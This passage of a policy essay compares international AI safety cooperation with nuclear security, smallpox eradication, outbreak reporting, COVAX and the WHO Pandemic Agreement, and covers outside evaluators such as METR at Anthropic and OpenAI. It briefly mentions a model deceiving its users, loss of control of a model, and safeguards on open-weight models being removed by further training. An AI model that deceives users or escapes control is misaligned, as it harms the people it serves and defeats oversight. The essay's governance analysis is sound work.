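The two lists are somewhat inconsistent. Evaluation frameworks appear on both. The report uses interpretability as its main example of entanglement, but it counts tools for explaining AI behaviour as separable and later recommends interpretability as work that might credibly be kept apart from capabilities. Sorting particular results would probably be better than sorting whole fields. For example, a finding that a model deceives its users could be safe to share even if the method used to uncover it is not.

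Work that doesn't advance capabilities may still be too sensitive to share. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) gives the example of testing whether a model could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Such tests can involve national security information that might leak to a rival country. The paper finds verification methods and shared protocols more suitable for cooperation.

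Reactor safety raises this problem less, because teaching a foreign operator to deal with a stuck valve does little to help that country build a bomb. The safety and security of nuclear weapons and weapons material is the closer precedent, but the report doesn't discuss it.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, examined American attempts to help rivals with nuclear safety technologies in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). According to Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Ding compared cases of cooperation and failure involving the Soviet Union, Russia and China. He found that for complex technologies, sharing information was not enough, and the two sides needed close technical cooperation and a great deal of trust because each risked exposing sensitive information.

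One of these technologies was the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from using a nuclear weapon without the right code. In the early 1960s, American officials could explain the basic idea to the Soviet Union without disclosing much. Later versions were more complex and more closely integrated with the weapon, so explaining them could reveal how the weapon worked. When Chinese scientists asked for help with these locks in the 1990s, the United States refused.

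Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that China and the United States both wanted scientific exchange after the political opening of the early 1970s. China was a latecomer and eager to learn, and the United States led in every part of the field. But exchanges between the two countries' weapons laboratories collapsed after a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing American warhead designs.

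RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws two lessons from the history of the locks: the United States may want to protect itself by making a competitor's AI safer, and experts who already know each other will find it easier to cooperate later. But the paper suggests that, to avoid advancing Chinese AI, it may be safer to work on risk management protocols or incident reporting than on technical matters. These resemble the organisational measures that the report lists as separable. They would help governments respond to accidents but would do less to solve the technical problem of controlling very capable AI.

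### Trusted intermediaries and selective disclosure

Blomquist and colleagues suggest sharing safety advances through trusted intermediaries or through selective disclosure, which would spread the main principles and methods while protecting sensitive details. Countries with advanced AI but no stake in a rivalry could also promote safety, though the leading AI powers are now rivals.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit in Washington, has acted as an intermediary in nuclear security, the protection of nuclear facilities and materials from theft and sabotage. In July 2026, it and two Chinese organisations held talks between American and Chinese experts at a training centre near Beijing that the two governments had opened together ten years earlier. Strategic competition has derailed official cooperation on nuclear security since the centre opened. The talks let experts exchange views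 and build relationships, but they can't commit either government to anything.

AI companies have tried a different kind of intermediary. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Outsiders can instead examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. Sizov reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's publications but can require redactions in narrow categories, including information about model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

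METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published that November, shows how much selective disclosure can leave out. It concerns how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted material, but readers had to take much of its reasoning on trust.

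OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) presents outside assessment as a way to check safety claims and avoid blind spots. OpenAI's terms for such assessment have varied. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI required its own communications and legal team to approve the published account. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

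Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Those examiners work for a government agency that can order a bank to change its conduct, but METR has no such power. In that respect it is closer to a WANO review team, although METR publishes its findings. These arrangements also depend on the companies' continued consent, and they don't connect rival countries. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, China can't accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential model weights and training processes. A Chinese company could admit a Chinese assessor, but American officials would then have to decide whether to believe the assessor.

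### How far the analogy goes

Sophia Hatz, of Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI governance from nuclear history. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language articles and reports, and followed up the references in those she selected. Each work had to engage with a nuclear case or theory and make recommendations for AI. Hatz sorted the works into four areas: the early control of powerful technologies, international security, international institutions and domestic safety regulation.

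In these works, researchers consistently point to several differences between AI and nuclear technology. AI is software, which is harder to monitor than uranium, and it develops much faster. Private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from the start. Countries also lack a shared view of AI's dangers comparable to the one about nuclear weapons that followed Hiroshima.

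Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without supplying a template, and that learning a nuclear policy would fail for AI is a useful lesson. An analogy can provide concepts, such as deterrence, that help people describe how AI differs. It can also show what to avoid. For example, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. Past proposals like this can also make people more willing to consider ambitious ideas today.

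This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it doesn't show that the resulting recommendations are sound. Hatz's review of how researchers use the analogy excluded works that discuss it without making recommendations, which may include some of the most sceptical. She finds the work on domestic safety regulation quite optimistic. One proposal is that AI developers should have to show that their risks stay below set limits, as nuclear operators do.

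A government could adopt that rule without waiting for an international agreement, so it suits the graduated approach. But Blomquist and colleagues also use nuclear history to suggest how national rules will grow into global ones. That argument requires AI to resemble nuclear power in the relevant ways, and two of the largest differences are AI's speed and the secrecy around it.

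## Pandemic and global health institutions

Siegel, Blomquist and colleagues use disease control as their model of a weakest-link good, one whose supply depends on the smallest contribution. A disease can appear in any country and spread to the rest, so surveillance has to cover every country. They also compare shared understanding of AI safety to medical knowledge, which becomes more valuable as more people add to it. They cite the COVID-19 pandemic as their example of failure, since critical medical supplies ran short and vaccines did not reach countries equitably.

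Siegel, Blomquist and colleagues list disease eradication as a public good but don't discuss smallpox, the only human disease ever eradicated. Its eradication is probably the best example of governments supplying a weakest-link good.

### Smallpox eradication

In 1967 smallpox still infected 10 to 15 million people a year, mostly in Africa and South Asia. North America and most of Europe had got rid of it but kept vaccinating because a single traveller could bring it back. In 1972 a pilgrim caught it in Iraq and took it home to Yugoslavia, which had not had a case since 1930. The virus infected 175 people and killed 35, and the government vaccinated about 18 million.

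In the late 1960s the United States spent roughly $150 million a year on vaccination and quarantine against smallpox, which it no longer had, and the vaccine killed several Americans a year. The eradication campaign that began in 1967 cost about $300 million in total, roughly a third of it from abroad. The United States therefore had enough to gain from eradication to justify paying for the whole campaign itself.

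No country could eradicate smallpox by spending money only at home, because every country with cases had to find them, including countries with civil wars and few clinics. The Soviet Union proposed a global campaign at the World Health Organization (WHO) in 1958, but the campaign made slow progress until WHO gave it a regular budget in 1967. WHO then checked the quality of vaccines, trained staff, collected regular case reports and helped pay for work that poor countries could not afford. Its teams gradually moved from mass vaccination to finding each outbreak and vaccinating the people around it. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977.

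The Soviet Union donated well over a billion doses of smallpox vaccine, without which WHO would have had far too little in the early years. The United States paid for and helped staff a programme in 20 countries of West and Central Africa, and an American doctor, Donald Henderson, led the campaign at WHO. Support from both superpowers also made it harder for any government to dismiss the campaign as the other side's project.

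Smallpox was unusually easy to eradicate because it had no animal host, caused a visible rash, and could be prevented for years with one dose of vaccine. A dangerous AI model may show no signs of danger until someone uses it in a new way. Every country could also stop vaccinating once smallpox was eradicated, but AI developers would have to continue safety work for as long as they built new systems.

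Military rivalry over smallpox continued despite the eradication campaign. The Soviet Union donated vaccine while secretly developing the virus as a weapon, one that became more dangerous once people stopped getting vaccinated. WHO's inspectors had looked for sick people, not weapons programmes. An AI agreement that monitored only companies' public products could similarly miss secret military systems.

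### Where the weak links are in AI

Smallpox could survive in any country with enough unvaccinated people, but most frontier AI development takes place in the United States and China. A country with no AI developers or large data centres can have very poor safety rules without endangering others through frontier development. The weakest link in AI safety is therefore more likely to be a careless company in California or Beijing than a poor country without a regulator.

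The weakest-link rule also fits AI less closely than it fits disease eradication. As long as smallpox survived anywhere, every country had to keep vaccinating, even if others had made progress. With AI, each developer adds its own risk. Suppose four companies each have a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, a fifth has a 20 per cent chance, and the risks are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.8 × 0.98⁴, or about 26 per cent. Bringing the fifth company down to 2 per cent reduces this to about 10 per cent. Removing all risk from the other four instead reduces it only to 20 per cent. So governments should deal with the worst developer first, but improvements at the others still help.

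The risk also grows with the number of developers. If each company carries a 2 per cent yearly risk, the combined yearly risk is about 10 per cent with five companies and about 64 per cent with fifty. Broad monitoring therefore becomes more important as more organisations gain the ability to build dangerous systems.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, spread this ability faster, and users can often remove their safeguards with a little further training. According to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), open-source models such as DeepSeek have helped to spread AI capabilities and lower their cost. The Conference, based in Beijing, warns that a regulatory gap in any single country could become a global risk. It calls this a "barrel effect", because a barrel holds only as much water as its shortest stave allows.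 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, one of Siegel and Blomquist's co-authors, co-led the programme behind the Conference's paper.

The barrel effect describes misuse better than it describes frontier development. Once a dangerous model can be downloaded, someone can use it from almost any country, so the risk may depend more on the least effective police force than on the least careful laboratory. But a few developers still decide whether to publish the weights of the most capable models. Testing a model before they decide is like containing an outbreak at its source.

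After publication, countries have to rely more on defences, such as repairing software flaws and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Some of these defences mainly protect the country that pays for them, so free-riding is less of a problem. But poorer countries may still need help paying for defences, and an attacker can use a badly defended country's computers to attack others.

### Reporting outbreaks and AI incidents

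Countries can respond to an outbreak only if they know about it. Under the International Health Regulations, which bind 196 states and territories, a government has 48 hours to assess reports of an urgent event. It then has 24 hours to notify WHO if the event may be a public health emergency of international concern. The government answers four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
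- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

Two yeses are enough to require notification. A few diseases, including smallpox and SARS, always require it.

Governments wrote these rules after China took about three months to report the first SARS cases to WHO in 2003. Governments still have reasons to delay, and WHO can't fine them for reporting late. Other countries may stop flights and trade, and nobody compensates the reporting country for its losses. After South Africa quickly reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, dozens of countries soon banned travel from southern Africa. Local officials may also hide an outbreak from their superiors, and some countries lack the laboratories to recognise a new disease.

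AI has no comparable global system. California and New York have passed laws requiring companies to report, but neither state has to share what it learns with other countries.

| Rules | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Health Regulations | Governments | WHO | 24 hours after assessing the event |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of frontier models | State emergency services office | 15 days after discovering the incident |
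| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | State authorities | 72 hours |

In California, a developer has only 24 hours to alert an authority if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law covers, for example, deaths or injuries caused by stolen model weights or loss of control of a model. Both states can fine companies, so they have stronger enforcement powers than WHO. But a company in Shanghai that trained a dangerous model would have no duty to tell either state if it did not offer the model there.

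AI companies have the same kinds of reasons to delay reporting as governments do. A report could lead to lawsuits, new rules or the loss of customers to a rival that kept quiet. It can also take a company weeks to work out whether a model did something dangerous or merely odd, so the starting point of a reporting deadline may matter as much as its length.

Besides receiving reports from governments, WHO can follow up news reports and other unofficial information and ask the government concerned to confirm them. It learned of COVID-19 this way on 31 December 2019, from a notice on the website of Wuhan's health authority. An international AI body could do the same with reports from researchers, users and whistleblowers, though it would still need a government or company to answer its questions.

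### COVID-19 vaccines and COVAX

COVID-19 vaccines are a useful test of how far one breakthrough, or "single best shot", can supply everyone. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and by the end of the year several companies had effective vaccines. The knowledge that a vaccine could work was a public good, but each dose could go to only one person.

COVAX tried to solve the distribution problem in advance. Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, ran it with WHO and CEPI, a body that funds vaccine development. Richer countries could buy doses through COVAX, while donors paid for doses for 92 lower-income economies. COVAX would also invest in several vaccines at once to protect its members if some vaccines failed. It aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, enough to protect the most vulnerable fifth of each country's population.

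But rich countries also signed their own contracts with manufacturers, often for several times as many doses as they needed, and got most of the early supply. COVAX raised much of its money too late to compete. It also depended heavily on one Indian manufacturer, and India stopped most vaccine exports during its own surge in the spring of 2021. COVAX didn't deliver its billionth dose until January 2022, when fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of any vaccine. By the time it closed at the end of 2023, it had delivered nearly 2 billion doses to 146 economies, though many of the doses came after the worst waves. COVAX's own partners estimate that it prevented at least 2.7 million deaths in the poorer economies.

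A safety technique is easier to distribute than a vaccine, because copying a research paper or code costs almost nothing. But using it may require scarce chips, trained engineers and access to a model's internals. A developer may also keep the technique secret because of the safety-capability paradox. Funding for a breakthrough should therefore come with an agreement on who may use the result, made before anyone knows who will succeed. COVAX had a plan for sharing doses, but rich countries were not obliged to buy only through it.

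### Markets, states and private investment

Blomquist and colleagues cite an objection to the public-goods framework from Nivedita Saksena's *Global Justice and the COVID-19 Vaccine* (2021). As they describe it, the framework focuses on market failures and justifies public action only where private incentives are insufficient. This limits the state to helping markets work, when it could provide the good itself. The framework also draws attention away from structural inequalities and the barriers that keep people from getting what they need. Blomquist and colleagues think the objection is particularly relevant to AI, where a few actors hold most of the capability, and mention a rights-based approach as an alternative.

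Public goods theory doesn't limit the state to such a small role. Economists have long used it to justify direct public provision, as with national defence, and governments supplied the vaccine and staff that ended smallpox. Saksena's objection is stronger on distribution. Because a vaccine dose is a private good, a public goods framework gives little guidance on who should get the first doses. Similarly, AI could become safe enough to avoid a catastrophe while most countries still had no access to the best systems and no say over them.

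Siegel, Blomquist and colleagues fear that companies would invest less in safety if they had to share the results. Whether that happens depends on how much secrecy is worth to the companies. Suppose a safety technique costs a company 10 to develop, and is worth 12 to it if rivals don't have the technique but only 7 if they do. The company gains 2 if it keeps the technique secret but loses 3 if it has to share, so a rule that simply required sharing would stop the research. If the technique is worth 30 to everyone else, a government could pay the company 6 to publish it. The company would then gain 3, more than it would from secrecy, and the rest of the world would get a technique worth 30 for a payment of 6.

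Governments funded COVID-19 vaccine research and ordered doses before they knew whether a vaccine would work. But they attached few conditions about sharing manufacturing know-how, so other producers depended on agreements with the companies. A similar contract for AI safety research could require publication from the start. It would be harder to write, because a large trial can show whether a vaccine works, but researchers have no equally reliable way to test whether a technique will control a much more capable model.

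The worry also applies more to some kinds of safety research than to others. Customers want models that follow instructions and don't leak their data, so companies have a commercial reason to work on both. They have less reason to study rare catastrophes, which would mostly harm other people, and public money would probably do more good there.

### The Pandemic Agreement

Failures during the COVID-19 pandemic led governments to negotiate a treaty on sharing, the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's members adopted on 20 May 2025. According to PAHO's *World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement* (2025), a committee had approved it the day before by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. Countries cannot sign it until WHO's members adopt an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. It will then need 60 ratifications to take effect.

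The annex is meant to set the terms of an exchange. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of pathogens that could cause a pandemic. In return, participating manufacturers would give WHO rapid access during a pandemic to a target of 20 per cent of the vaccines, tests and treatments they produce. According to Think Global Health, half of this would be donated and the rest made available at affordable prices.

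The dispute behind this trade is older than COVID-19. Around the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples with WHO because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. In 2011 WHO's members agreed to a similar exchange, which is a working precedent but covers only influenza viruses.

Negotiators missed their first deadline for the annex, in May 2026. WHO's *Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly* (2026) records a decision to continue the talks until May 2027, or until a special session in 2026 if they finished early. In November, after a ninth round of talks, negotiators were aiming to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

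Countries disagree about when the duty to share begins. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports for the advocacy group Third World Network that many countries, particularly developed ones, want notification within 24 hours of identifying a dangerous pathogen. Others want to assess the risk first, since a virus found in a remote animal population may pose no immediate threat to people. One delegate from a developing country said their country could not accept a duty to share while developed countries refused to share benefits early in an outbreak.

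The African countries insist that access and benefits have equal weight. Under their proposal, countries or regions would hold pathogen samples and data, and a manufacturer would get access only after accepting a data agreement and signing a benefit-sharing contract with WHO (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, a briefing for the advocacy group Knowledge Ecology International, doubts that this gives countries much leverage, because a manufacturer can often get the same pathogen elsewhere and it may be impossible to prove which sample or sequence it used. Restrictions could also slow scientific collaboration. Love would impose the duty to share benefits when a company seeks permission to sell a product, because governments have more reliable power over the company then. According to Cullinan, Pakistan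 responds that finding a sequence somewhere does not replace timely, lawful and traceable access, and that countries will share faster when they can see what they get back.

### What an AI agreement would exchange

In an AI version of this trade, countries and companies would share reports of incidents, dangerous capabilities and ways around safeguards. In return they would get defensive tools, help with testing, and perhaps access to advanced models or computing power. The 24-hour dispute would arise here as well. A company may discover in a laboratory test that its model can help design a weapon, before anyone outside has used the model. Governments would have to decide whether that discovery alone requires a report.

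The main difficulty is that the parties have less to trade in AI than in global health. New pathogens often appear in countries that don't make vaccines, so vaccine producers need those countries to share them. The companies that build the most dangerous AI systems already hold most of the information about them and many of the tools to protect against them. Poorer countries could offer reports of failures in local languages and services, which developers might otherwise miss, but these reports are worth much less to a developer than a new virus is to a vaccine company.

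Love's proposal may therefore suit AI better than the original trade. Even a country with no AI developers can set conditions for selling AI services to its citizens. A large group of such countries could require any company selling there to report incidents and share basic safety tools. This resembles the IDAIS scientists' suggestion of making market access conditional on safety. The requirement would affect companies that want customers in those countries, but not military programmes or developers that give their models away.

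### The United States and WHO

The United States helped end smallpox through WHO, but CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) announced that the country had left the organisation on 22 January 2026. The government blamed WHO's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform and political influence from member states. It stopped funding WHO and recalled US staff.

WHO's members have not fully accepted the US withdrawal. When the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave after a year's notice if it had paid its dues. It owes $260 million for 2024 and 2025, according to Ratopati's *WHO Executive Board Sidesteps US Declaration to Withdraw from Organization*. In May 2026 the World Health Assembly moved to suspend US voting rights by 2027 because of the debt, according to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s*, which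 describes the country's status as in limbo, with further dues potentially building up.

China now pays more of WHO's compulsory dues than any other country, but its voluntary donations remained low in 2025, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026). The American departure also weakens the Pandemic Agreement, because some of the most important vaccine companies are American. These companies could still sign contracts with WHO, but the treaty would not require the US government to help.

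### Early warning and emergency powers

The World Internet Conference draws a more ambitious lesson from global health than Blomquist and colleagues do. In its paper, it praises the WHO's system of outbreak reporting, source tracing and emergency response, and proposes that AI governance copy that system's early warnings and rapid joint action. Companies and research institutions would have to share information on risks during development, and the United Nations would have the central role. Blomquist and colleagues want to build rules locally and nationally first.

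WHO's record supports the proposal for early warning better than the one for joint action. The Conference wants international mechanisms that, in an emergency, could suspend hazardous research, restrict funding or halt a dangerous deployment. WHO can recommend measures to governments but cannot impose them, and the Pandemic Agreement expressly denies it any authority to order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccination. When its experts went to Wuhan in early 2021 to study the origins of COVID-19, they needed China's permission and did not get all the patient data they asked for. An AI agency that could stop a company's research would need much more authority than governments have given WHO.
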